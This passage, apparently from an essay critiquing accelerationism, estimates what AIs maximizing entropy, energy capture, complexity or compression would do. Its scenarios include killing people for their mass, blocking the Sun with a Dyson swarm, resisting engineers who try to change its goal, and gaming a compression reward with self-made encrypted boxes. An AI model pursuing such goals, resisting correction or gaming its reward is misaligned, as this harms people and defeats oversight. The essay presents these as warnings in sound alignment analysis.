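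Because M is squared, a hole with twice the mass has four times the entropy, so the best place to put matter is a hole that is already huge. The one at the center of the Milky Way has the mass of about 4.3 million Suns. Adding a small mass m to it raises S/k by about 8πGMm/ħc. For the Earth, that is 3 × 10⁷⁸, some 10²³ times more than the roughly 7 × 10⁵⁴ it would produce by staying where it is and turning sunlight into heat for another five billion years.

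The Sun and its planets circle the galaxy at about 230 kilometers per second. Cancelling the Earth's share of that motion, so that it fell towards the galaxy's center, would take at least 1.6 × 10³⁵ joules, as much energy as the Sun puts out in 13 years. The fall would last tens of millions of years, and the AI would have to aim the Earth precisely. Nobody knows how to do this, but the effort required would be far smaller than the gain. An AI that cared only about the current rate of entropy production would never start, because the gain is so far off.

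The universe already stores its entropy this way. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, a census that came out in a journal in 2010, added up the entropy in the part of the universe we can observe:

| Component | Entropy (S/k) |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes | 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Black holes left by dead stars | 6 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Light and other photons | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
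| Neutrinos left over from the early universe | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Dark matter | 2 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 1 × 10⁸¹ |

Supermassive black holes contain about 3 × 10²³ times as much entropy as all the stars. Planets and living things contain too little to be listed separately.

The top figure is uncertain because it depends on the number of the very largest black holes. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues used newer data in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) and got 9 × 10¹⁰¹, about 360 times less. That is still more than a trillion times the entropy of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. They also warn that physicists have no single definition of entropy that works equally well for gases, black holes and curved space, so past estimates have involved some "hand-waving". An error of a few powers of ten wouldn't move stars above black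 holes, because the gap between them is more than twenty powers of ten.

A civilization would produce little entropy compared with a single merger of black holes. *GW250114*, named after a burst of gravitational waves, describes a recent merger of two black holes with 33.6 and 32.2 times the Sun's mass. If the merged hole kept about 95 percent of their mass, its entropy exceeded their combined entropy by roughly 10⁸⁰ k, even after allowing for its spin. A Type III civilization, which has the power of a whole galaxy, would need more than 100 trillion years to produce that much, even if it released all its heat at the temperature of empty space. If its engineers kept two such holes from merging to protect an inhabited planet, an entropy maximizer would count the rescue as a disaster that the civilization could hardly ever make up for.

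Egan and Lineweaver expect the accelerating expansion of the universe to stop the largest structures from growing, and galaxies that drift too far apart can never come together again. An AI that wanted to maximize total entropy production might therefore start gathering stars immediately, while leaving its coal unburned for a long time.

The AI would also be working towards a state of maximum entropy. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) applies one bound to the matter in today's observable universe, by which its total entropy can't rise much above 10¹²³ k. Egan and Lineweaver point out that life can exist only because entropy hasn't yet reached its limit. If the AI succeeded completely, no usable energy would remain, and nothing could live, think or compute anywhere.

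### What a person is worth to it

An adult at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, which over 80 years produces entropy of about 6 × 10³¹ k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If the AI dropped that person's 70-kilogram body into the black hole at the center of the galaxy, it would produce about 3 × 10⁵⁵ k, more than sunlight on Earth will produce in five billion years. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes a similar comparison and finds that throwing bacteria's food into any realistic black hole formed from a star produces more entropy than letting the bacteria eat it, however many generations they go through. The paper adapts a well-known line about AI to say that the universe neither hates nor loves people, but they have mass that a black hole can swallow.

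The entropy gained by dropping something into a black hole depends on its mass. A 70-kilogram surgeon, a pig of the same weight and 70 kilograms of gravel would therefore be worth the same to the AI once they reached the black hole, and a rainforest would be worth as much as an equal mass of mud.

People might be useful to the AI for a while along the way. Early on, it would need workers to run its mines and power stations and to build its first rockets. Those workers would need food and air, so the AI would also have to look after farms and some wild ecosystems. It would protect them for the same reason that the dam-building AI spared a town full of dam workers, and it would lose that reason once machines could do the work with fewer resources.

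Such an AI might not kill anyone straight away. If it were patient, it would lose very little by leaving a few million people alone for a thousand years, because their planet's mass would still be available afterwards. But it would gain nothing by sparing them, so even a slight risk that they would interfere could be reason enough to kill them. Once the AI's own computers had nothing left to build, a consistent maximizer would use them to produce entropy too, as it had used everyone else.

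### "Utility" instead of entropy

An accelerationist can fairly reply that nobody wants any of this, because the aim in the *Notes* is to turn free energy into utility. On that reading, entropy is an unavoidable byproduct, like the smoke from a steam train.

This is a good answer to the black shell and the black hole. It also better explains what accelerationists do. Someone who wants utility should get as much of it as possible from each joule, which usually means producing less entropy for the same result. Verdon does this when he designs chips that need less power.

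But the physics in the *Notes* was about dissipation. Even if the universe did favor matter that turned free energy into entropy as fast as possible, that would not be evidence that it favored utility. Accelerationists can give up entropy as a goal, but they then lose the main reason they offered for thinking the universe favored their goals.

They would still have to define utility. If utility is whatever helps a thing survive and copy itself, as their first tenet suggests, a mining machine that covered the Earth with copies of itself would create an enormous amount of it, and mold on bread creates some too. The definition is also nearly circular, because the thing captures energy to survive and survives to capture more.

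Their account of capitalism suggests another answer, that utility is whatever buyers will pay for. Prices are often a decent guide to what people want, but a father who can't afford his daughter's insulin adds nothing to demand, while a collector buying his tenth yacht adds a great deal. If machines came to own most of the money, utility would mostly be whatever machines would pay for, which could include a black shell around the Earth.

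Utility could also mean what makes life go well for beings that can feel. That would rule out the shell and make welfare the goal, and physics would only help people work out how much energy they needed to reach it. Verdon wants a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, so he usually falls back on energy capture, which can be measured in watts.

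## What would an AI that maximized energy capture do to the Earth?

Suppose an engineer makes energy capture, Verdon's preferred measure of progress, an AI's only final goal. Energy capture here means only the power, in watts, that passes through the AI's own machines, so the AI would keep building power stations and solar panels. Painting the planet black to absorb more sunlight wouldn't help, because sunlight that only warms the ground doesn't pass through those machines.

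An AI that maximized energy capture would start from a small base. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 for all purposes, including AI. That is an average of 47 billion watts, or a quarter of one percent of the power people use. Spread over the Earth's surface, it comes to about a ten-thousandth of a watt per square meter, compared with about 240 watts of absorbed sunlight. The carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply AI already matters, but the heat from its chips has no noticeable effect on the global climate.

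In 2025 the agency projected that data centers would use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, a rate that doubles their use about every five years. If they somehow kept up that pace, data centers alone would use 10¹⁶ watts, the power of a Type I civilization, in about 90 years.

### Four centuries of growth

Energy use that grows by 2.3 percent a year becomes ten times larger each century. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, takes this as roughly the historical rate and projects it forward in a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, which UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits* summarizes. Power use would rise from 18 trillion watts to about 100 trillion in 2100 and 1,000 trillion in 2200. In 400 years people would use more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in 1,300 years more than the Sun's whole output.

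The first of these dates is easy to check. Sunlight delivers 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts to the Earth, about 9,200 times as much as people use now. At 2.3 percent annual growth, energy use would reach that level in ln(9,200) / ln(1.023), or 401, years. If people used only a tenth as much energy today, they would reach it about a century later. At 1 percent annual growth, it would take about 920 years, so the growth rate matters more than the starting level.

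Nearly all that energy would end up as heat, however clean its source. A fusion plant emits no carbon dioxide, but its electricity turns motors and runs chips, and they get warm. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it to space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to lose. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this law to estimate how waste heat would warm a planet like ours. With their figures for the Earth, it becomes

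T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

Here 288 kelvins is the Earth's average surface temperature, 238 watts per square meter is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and Q is the waste heat in the same units as the sunlight.

Suppose a civilization reaches Type I on fusion power alone. Its 10¹⁶ watts, spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters, release about 19.6 watts of waste heat per square meter. That is 8.2% of the 238 watts per square meter the Earth absorbs from sunlight. Temperature varies with the fourth root of the total, and the fourth root of 1.082 is 1.02, so the waste heat alone warms the planet by nearly 6 degrees, from 288 kelvins to almost 294.

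Balbi and Lingam use 6 kelvins of warming as a danger threshold. They cite simulations in which warming that much rapidly could make biodiversity collapse worldwide, as the loss of some species causes others to die out. They also cite an estimate that 12 kelvins of warming would make large parts of the Earth too hot for placental mammals, including people. At about 42 kelvins of warming, enough water vapor may rise into the upper atmosphere for the planet to start losing its oceans to space.

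The table applies their formula to growth at 2.3 percent a year, with all the energy coming from sources such as fusion and all the heat released on Earth.

| Stage | Power (watts) | Kardashev rating | Years from now | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 0 | 0.01 K |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 275 | 6 K |
| Oceans start to escape | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.09 | 370 | 42 K |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 400 | 72 K |
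| Surface at water's boiling point | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.13 | 410 | 85 K |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 1,350 | over 60,000 K |

The formula probably understates the warming, because it leaves out atmospheric changes such as extra water vapor. When Balbi and Lingam tested it against climate simulations for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 kelvins of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. The later rows are also too mild if the Earth can't radiate much more than 282 watts per square meter, the lowest of the runaway-greenhouse limits in the previous section. The Earth already radiates about 240, so another 42 might be enough to boil the oceans. Growth of 2.3 percent a year would add that much in about 310 years.

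Balbi and Lingam also calculate that a civilization confined to one planet would make it uninhabitable at a Kardashev rating of 0.85 to 0.9. That range looks like a mistake, because their own formula puts the danger close to Type I. A rating of 0.9 means 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2 watts per square meter, which by the formula would warm the Earth by only 0.6 kelvins.

### Solar panels and laser beams

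Solar power adds less heat than fusion, since the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. The heat it does add comes from light that the ground would have reflected. If black panels cover ground that reflects 30 percent of sunlight, as the Earth does on average, then 30 percent of what they absorb is new heat. A panel that turns a fifth of its light into electricity absorbs five joules for each joule of electricity, so it adds 1.5 joules of heat, compared with three for a nuclear plant with an efficiency of one third.

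If the AI covered the whole Earth with perfect solar panels, it would collect 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts and reach a rating of 1.12. The planet would then be as black as the one in the previous section, and its oceans would face the same danger.

In Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, an economist asks Murphy whether engineers could send the heat away. Murphy replies that people can beam lasers and radio waves into space, but those are high-grade, low-entropy energy, while waste heat is what remains after energy has been used. An engine could turn some of that heat into laser light only by releasing the rest somewhere colder, and on a uniformly hot planet the only colder place is space.

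### Would anyone stop in time?

Murphy uses his figures to show that growth at the historical rate must end, and he stresses that they are not a prediction. He expects the period of rapid growth to be short compared with the life of civilization.

The economic reply is that people can become richer without using ever more energy. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) combines simple models of the economy and the climate. Depending on which plausible assumptions are used, waste heat either never limits economic growth or limits it within a few hundred years. Faster population growth can postpone the limit, because more people produce more inventions. Abbot and Malani also find that people can switch away from resources that run short, and conclude that economic growth might last for a thousand years or more.

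That is reassuring about human beings, but not about an energy maximizer, which would put whatever energy it saved into building more power stations.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect the Earth's capacity to shed heat, more than data or capital, to become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. They still want AI to grow, and give an "unequivocal no" to the question of whether growth should stop because of this limit.

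One reason Zhu and Zhu give is that nature favors systems that increase the flow of energy, so halting growth would go against the nature of life. This is close to the maximum entropy production principle, which fails as a general law. The argument also conflicts with their own proposal to cap the heat that civilization releases, since a duty to increase energy flow would forbid the cap.

Their other, more practical reason is that they think AI could save far more energy than it uses, for example by planning better routes for ships or by reducing bureaucracy and war. They suggest judging AI by how much waste each joule of computing prevents. If one joule permanently prevents ten joules of waste elsewhere, they say, more computing cools the planet. AI could well save more energy than it uses in shipping. But all the waste heat people now release warms the Earth by only about a hundredth of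 a degree, so for now saving fuel would matter almost entirely because it avoids carbon dioxide emissions.

Zhu and Zhu then describe four possible futures. Without AI, the heat the economy produces grows until it exceeds the Earth's limit. On the "environmentalist" path, society leaves most of the energy that AI saves unused, so its total use falls. On the "accelerationist" path, it puts all the savings into more AI and runs as close to the limit as it is willing to risk. The "centrist" path, which they prefer, also reinvests the savings but holds total heat at about today's level. They reject the accelerationist path because if the planet is already at its limit, a solar storm or an unforeseen climate feedback could push it over.

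An energy maximizer would have less reason for caution than accelerationists who want to keep the biosphere going. Ecosystems might collapse at 294 kelvins, but many chips still work at 353 kelvins (80 °C), so the Earth could warm by tens of degrees beyond that point with little harm to the AI's own equipment. A runaway greenhouse, at 1,400 kelvins, would ruin any machines on the ground. The AI would try to prevent one if it still had machines there, but it could have moved them by then.

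### Building a Dyson swarm

The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much power as reaches the Earth. The AI could collect this power by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson popularized the idea in 1960. The swarm wouldn't need great structural strength, because each collector would follow its own orbit. The AI could use the first collectors to power the construction of the rest.

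*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, from the planet Mercury. The paper examines how easily a civilization could spread between galaxies, and so why we see no sign of one that has. Mercury is a suitable source of material because it is close to the Sun and its gravity is weak. Half of its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms of collector per square meter, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimeter thick.

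Armstrong and Sandberg start their robots with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury, where the panels receive about 9 billion watts of sunlight. They assume that a third of this becomes usable power and that a tenth of the usable power goes into throwing material into space, at 9 million joules per kilogram. That lifts about 33 kilograms a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. If half the material is usable, it makes about 670 square kilometers of new collectors, which supply the power to lift far more.

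"Eternity in Six Hours" allows five years to turn each load of material from Mercury into working solar collectors. At 670-fold growth per round, about six rounds would cover the whole sphere around the Sun. The paper's fuller calculation takes 31 years, with most of Mercury dismantled in the last four. Progress is slow at first because the robots have little power. In about 80 minutes, the Sun gives off enough energy to pull Mercury apart.

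In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman objects that the planet would overheat. If its surface had to shed the Sun's full power as heat, it would reach 97,000 kelvins, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000. By the blogger's method, disassembly could take about 50 years if the surface were held at 4,000 kelvins, but would take more than 800 at 2,000 kelvins. Thinner collectors would require less material from Mercury, and robots could also mine asteroids. The heat limit is a good objection to the 31-year schedule, and it might give people on Earth more time to respond. But 800 years would be a short delay to an AI that expected the Sun to shine for another five billion years.

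### Shading, heating or dismantling

A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would lie between the Sun and the Earth, and a complete one would end daylight. The Earth's temperature would then depend on whether the AI used the energy or stored it.

If the AI used all the energy for computing, the swarm would radiate it again as heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a Dyson sphere's outer temperature depends only on the star's output and the sphere's radius. At Mercury's distance it would be about 630 kelvins, too cool to glow visibly. The Earth would receive roughly as much energy as it does now, but as infrared radiation, so it might stay warm while its plants died from lack of visible light.

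If the AI stored the energy, the Earth would freeze. Dai (1997), in *PHYS*, imagined a civilization that wanted to keep as much of the Sun's output as possible, perhaps as antimatter. Dai pointed out that the efficiency of the civilization's heat engine would determine both the share it kept and the temperature of the sphere around the Sun. A perfect engine at Mercury's distance would keep about 95 percent and release the rest from a surface at about 300 kelvins. The Earth would then receive about a twentieth of the energy it gets now and cool to around −140 °C.

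Collectors outside the Earth's orbit would have the opposite effect. Sunlight would still reach us, but warm panels would replace the cold, dark sky on every side. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) studied a sphere of solar cells, which need to be far from the Sun because they work badly when hot. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, his complete sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would warm our planet by 140 kelvins.

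Peters also found a version that people might survive. It would cover 22 percent of a sphere around the Sun, at 2.13 times the Earth's distance. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, collect 4 percent of the Sun's output, and warm the Earth by less than 3 kelvins. That is still about as much warming as we are currently on course to cause, and Peters thinks people would need a way to control the Earth's temperature before they tried it. He told pv magazine that the project is, at least today, "absurd and comical".

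A maximizer would have little reason to accept this compromise. It would probably start at Mercury's distance, because a complete sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance has 30 times the area of one at Mercury's and needs that much more material. The inner sphere would lie between the Sun and the Earth, so the Earth would lose its sunlight first, even if the AI didn't want this or take any account of it.

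Later the AI might also build farther out. With ideal engines, a complete sphere at Peters's distance could keep about 98 percent of the Sun's energy instead of 95. The difference is more than 70 million times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At the thickness Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the outer sphere would weigh 5 × 10²⁴ kilograms. If only half of a planet's material were usable, building it would take more than the whole mass of the Earth.

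The AI would then have a reason to dismantle the Earth. Lifting all of the Earth's matter out of its gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The extra power would supply that much energy in seven months, or in six years if only a tenth of the energy spent went into lifting. Dismantling is less certain than shading, though, because thinner collectors might let the AI build enough of them from Mercury and a few asteroids. If taking the Earth apart gained no energy, the AI would leave it in one piece, but the collectors would already have blocked its sunlight.

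### Moving industry into space

Accelerationists can reply that we could avoid overheating the Earth by expanding into space, where Verdon already imagines much of our computing. The physics supports them. Balbi and Lingam list this expansion as one way for a civilization to pass Type I without ruining its home planet, because it could release its heat over a much larger area. Zhu and Zhu call space a "thermal quarantine" for computing. But they add that a vacuum is a good insulator, so data centers in orbit would need radiators covering several square kilometers. Each data center, they say, would also have to keep more heat off the Earth than its launch released.

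SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has begun to plan along these lines. On January 30, 2026, it applied to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers. The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), quoted the company as calling them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". ISS Tracker's *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation* reports that, in the same filing, SpaceX said the satellites would greatly reduce the environmental impact of data centers on the ground and spoke of serving billions of people. SpaceX is thus treating energy as a means to human welfare, at least for now.

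The FCC approved SpaceX's plan to launch a million orbital data centers on November 25, 2026. According to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, the company must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half of them by November 2038 and all by November 2040. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes open questions about the plan's technical feasibility and about crowding in orbit.

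Even a complete constellation would be a very small first step. The satellites would be 70 to 75 meters long, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). If each were a square 75 meters on a side and used all the light that fell on it, both generous assumptions, a million of them would collect 7.7 × 10¹² watts, about 40 percent of the power people use today. That would raise humanity's Kardashev rating by 0.015, and Type II would still require more than ten trillion times as much power.

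The satellites would also be rather close to the Earth to serve as a quarantine. Szondy gives their altitude as 500 to 1,002 kilometers, where the Earth fills between a quarter and a third of the sky around them. A satellite that radiated evenly in all directions would send that share of its heat toward the Earth. Engineers could reduce the share by turning the radiators edge-on to the Earth, and the heat wouldn't matter much at the scale of this plan. A civilization that wanted to go far beyond Type I would have to put its machines much farther away.

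People who care about the Earth could do that and stop before the collectors did serious harm. Peters's partial swarm would produce 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts, which rates 1.92 on the Kardashev scale, compared with 2.06 for the Sun's whole output. That is 800 billion times today's supply, which would surely be enough for someone who wanted energy to cure diseases or explore the galaxy. They could also build a much larger swarm and leave a gap for the tiny share of sunlight that the Earth needs.

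To an energy maximizer, Peters's swarm would waste 96 percent of the Sun's energy. It would move into space for the same reason as SpaceX, to get more sunlight, but protecting the Earth would not be one of its goals. If a gap in the collectors reduced its power even slightly, it would close the gap unless it had some other use for the Earth.

Somebody else could impose a limit. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) worry that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will learn to pursue growth as a goal. They propose caps on resource use and "satisficing", which means aiming for enough of something rather than as much as possible. They don't show that today's training makes AI systems want economic growth, but their remedy fits this case well. An AI told to supply 10¹⁴ watts from orbit and then stop building could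 leave the Earth its daylight and oceans.

SpaceX's license sets a cap of this kind, since the company would need further permission to launch more than a million satellites. The cap will hold only as long as regulators are able and willing to enforce it. If they judged progress by energy capture alone, they would have no reason to refuse a request for more satellites.

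## What would an AI that maximized complexity or intelligence do?

Accelerationists can say that energy matters because of the complexity or intelligence it supports. Verdon calls the total intelligence of civilization "the ultimate good". But an engineer who gave an AI this goal would first have to choose how to measure complexity or intelligence, and the AI's behavior would depend heavily on that choice.

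### Measuring complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million 1s, because it only has to repeat one instruction. A million coin tosses have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program has to contain nearly the whole list. A novel falls in between, and a good compression program might shrink one from 4 million bits to 1 million.

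An AI that maximized Kolmogorov complexity would overwrite every library with noise. It would treat matter much as an entropy maximizer would. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) explain in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that the Kolmogorov complexity of a typical random sample is close to the entropy of the process that generated it. By this measure, a cloud of hot, well-mixed gas is more complex than a city built from the same atoms.

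The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a better candidate, logical depth, in the 1980s. It is roughly the time that the shortest program for a string takes to run. Repetitive strings are shallow because a short loop can print them quickly, and random strings are shallow because a program can simply contain them and copy them out. A short program can produce a deep string, such as the final state of a detailed simulation, only after a very long computation. Bennett also proved that deep objects can't arise quickly from shallow ones. This makes depth a promising measure of what is precious about living things, which took billions of years to evolve.

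In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose basing a whole moral code on depth, with duties to preserve it, to increase it, and to support whatever does either. From these duties they derive protection for people, animals, works of art and scientific theories, all of which have long histories.

A maximizer would probably find deeper things to make. It could, for example, run every program up to 60 bits long for up to 10²⁰ steps and record when each one stops. A short program can specify the whole table, but filling it in might take 10³⁸ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that would avoid most of the work. Nothing in the table would be alive or of much use to anyone, but once it was finished, the AI could raise the limit and start again.

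*Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attempts to repair the goal by rewarding depth that builds on human history and penalizing depth that doesn't. A commenter objected that the AI could still replace a thinking brain with one whose neurons fired to spell out the running times of computer programs. The post's author eventually agreed that something was "seriously wrong" with the formulas.

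Eric Chaisson's energy rate density measures watts per kilogram, and some stars score higher on it than people do. A one-kilogram kettle that draws 2,000 watts scores a thousand times as high as a human body. An AI maximizing the average could build heaters and get rid of matter that uses little power, such as oceans and trees. Vidal and Delahaye add that the measure misses improvements in computing. A modern microprocessor can do about a million times as many operations for the same energy as a computer from forty years earlier, but this does not raise its score. A painting scores zero because no energy flows through it.

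The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information, written Φ, as a measure of consciousness. Roughly, it is how much more information a system's present state carries about its past than its parts carry separately about their own pasts. Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Their current positions together reveal both earlier positions, which is 2 bits of information, but neither switch's position reveals anything about where that same switch was before. In a simple version of the measure, Φ is therefore 2 bits. If each switch just kept its own position, Φ would be zero because the switches would carry as much information separately as together.

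In 2014 Aaronson pointed out that a big enough network of simple logic gates, wired in a regular pattern, could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing anyone would call intelligent. He thought this refuted Tononi's theory. Tononi accepted the consequence and held that a simple grid of gates could be conscious. An AI that maximized Φ would presumably turn planets into such grids. If Tononi is right, the grids would have some kind of experience, but nobody knows whether it would be worth having.

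### Cream in coffee

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure that would be low for both order and noise and high for the structures that form in between. Their example was a cup of coffee with cream on top. The cup is easy to describe before the cream spreads and after it has mixed in completely, but halfway through, a description would have to include every swirl.

The researchers simulated the cup as a square grid, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped two neighboring cells with different contents. To estimate entropy, the researchers compressed an exact picture of the grid with the compression program gzip and measured the file size. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the picture to remove random detail and leave the large shapes. They did this by averaging the cells in a small square around each point and rounding the result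 to mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed. They then compressed the blurred picture and called the size of the resulting file its apparent complexity.

As the cream spread, the estimated entropy rose towards a maximum, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the cup's width, and maximum entropy grew in proportion to the number of cells.

The researchers compared this with a control in which each cream particle wandered independently and any number could share a cell. They proved that apparent complexity stays small in the control if the blurred squares are big enough. Chance fluctuations nearly cancel out within each square, so its shade stays close to the expected one. Anyone who knows the cup's width, n, and the number of steps, t, can calculate the expected shades. Describing the blurred picture therefore takes at most about log₂ n + log₂ t bits,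 plus a fixed amount for the program. For a cup 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, that is about 20 bits plus the program.

At first the control also showed a rise and fall, because of a flaw in the method. Where a shade was close to a rounding boundary, tiny fluctuations caused some cells to be rounded up and others down, leaving a ragged line that took extra space to describe. When the researchers used seven shades and smoothed these lines, the control's curve flattened, but the main model's curve still rose and fell.

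The hump turned out to be a mistake as well. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson reported that the probability theorist Brent Werness had found a serious error a few days after publication. A mathematical result from 2009 implies that the main model never becomes complex either. More ragged lines probably caused the hump.

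So neither simulation shows complexity rising and then falling, as it does in real coffee. About ten years later, Carroll suggested in a podcast that people could test this with a phone, because a photograph of half-mixed cream makes a larger file than one taken before or after mixing. Real liquids form swirls and tendrils, while the simulated particles only jostled their neighbors. Aaronson hoped to get complexity from a model in which a tendril of cream wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail.

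The failed simulation is still good evidence that entropy and complexity are different goals. Entropy rose to its maximum in both versions of the cup without any complex structure forming along the way. Aaronson made a similar point about energy in a reply to a reader, writing that the rate at which the control cup uses up free energy should rise, peak and fall even though no interesting structure ever forms.

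An entropy maximizer would stir the cup until it was uniform. An AI that wanted apparent complexity would stop while there was still a lot to describe, then use free energy to keep the cup that way. The two would also have opposite aims for the universe, which began hot and smooth and will probably end cold and empty in about 10¹⁰⁰ years. Stars, planets and living things exist only in between, so the complexity maximizer would try to delay the end, while the entropy maximizer would try to hasten it.

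But the AI could achieve higher apparent complexity than swirls have by filling the cup with blotches just large enough to survive the blurring, each randomly chosen to be cream or coffee. The result would be noise again, on a coarser scale, which no compression program could compress much. Carroll says in the podcast that he doesn't much mind which definition of complexity people use, since he wants to study many kinds. That is reasonable for a scientist, but an engineer has to give the AI one definition, and the AI will look for whatever scores highest on it.

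### Rewarding better compression

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more appealing goal for an AI, which was to keep getting better at compressing what it observes. Science does this, because a short law can replace a long table of measurements. Schmidhuber thought art did something similar. He hoped an AI with this goal would explore the universe and make beautiful things.

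The reward depends on improvement, so the AI gets nothing for pure noise or for a pattern it already knows. Suppose an AI has a table of 10,000 planetary positions that takes up 400,000 bits. If it discovers the law of the orbits, it needs to store only the law, a few starting values and the small measurement errors. Together these take 150,000 bits, so the AI has made 250,000 bits of progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI safety, replied from the audience that the AI could do far better by building boxes that encrypt data. Each box picks a secret key at random, uses it to encrypt a million 1s, and sends the result to the AI. The result looks random, so the AI has to store all million bits. Then the box reveals the key, which may be only 256 bits long, and the AI can replace the stored bits with the key and a short instruction to encrypt a million 1s. The AI has learned nothing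 of interest, but it has made nearly a million bits of progress, about four times as much as it made from astronomy.

The AI also can't get bored, because every new box has a new key. It may know that all the boxes contain 1s, but without the key it can't use that fact to compress the stream. The stream's Kolmogorov complexity was low all along, and the AI earned its reward by making a short description hard to find and then revealing it. An AI that could build a billion such boxes would have little reason to study the outside world.

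Schmidhuber could exclude streams that the AI has arranged for itself. But scientists also arrange what they observe in experiments, so he would need a rule to separate worthwhile experiments from pointless ones, and the compression score can't supply one. Yudkowsky argued more generally in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that people can give an AI good goals, but not with one simple principle.

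Compression progress can still be a useful guide for a machine that serves some other purpose. Schmidhuber and Herrmann, in *Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, define an interesting object as one from which a learner can expect further compression progress, and use this to choose what the learner should study next. If such a learner began collecting encrypted boxes, its engineers could see that it had stopped learning anything useful and change the rule, but a maximizer whose final goal was compression would have strong reason to stop them from changing it.

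### Measuring intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, gives their formula as

I(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be anything from a simple game to a simulated economy. V is how well the agent does in that environment, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so success in a simple environment adds much more to the total than success in a complicated one.

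Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, but it measures the ability of one agent, so a second agent just as clever adds nothing. If performance in each environment lies between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 1. An AI that maximized it would try to build one extremely capable machine, then keep adding memory and processors for smaller and smaller gains.

A thermodynamic definition might suit accelerationists better. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence by how much a system raises the chance of outcomes that are rare but valid:

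I = (P − δ) / δ

δ is the probability that one of these outcomes would happen if matter were left to itself, and P is its probability with the system at work. A stone changes nothing, so P equals δ and its score is zero. If an outcome would happen by chance once in a million trials and a machine brings it about every time, the machine scores 999,999.

Chattopadhyay also proves that a machine's score is limited by its model of the world as well as its power to change the future. Suppose a machine can make any future it aims for at most 1,001 times as likely, but its internal model recognizes only 30 percent of the rare, valid futures, weighted by their probability. If it doesn't make the others any likelier, its score can't exceed 1,000 × 0.3, or 300. A high score therefore requires a good model of the world, including the machine's own place in it, which fits most people's idea of intelligence.

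Requiring outcomes to be "valid" keeps the measure from rewarding noise, but the meaning of "valid" depends on the subject. For a text, it might mean that the sentences are coherent and true, and for an organism, that it stays alive. For a physical system, Chattopadhyay takes it to mean that the laws of physics allow the outcome. An AI using this last meaning could get an extremely high score by turning the solar system into the intricate crystal imagined in the Foundation for American Innovation essay, because the crystal would almost never form by chance but would break no law of physics.

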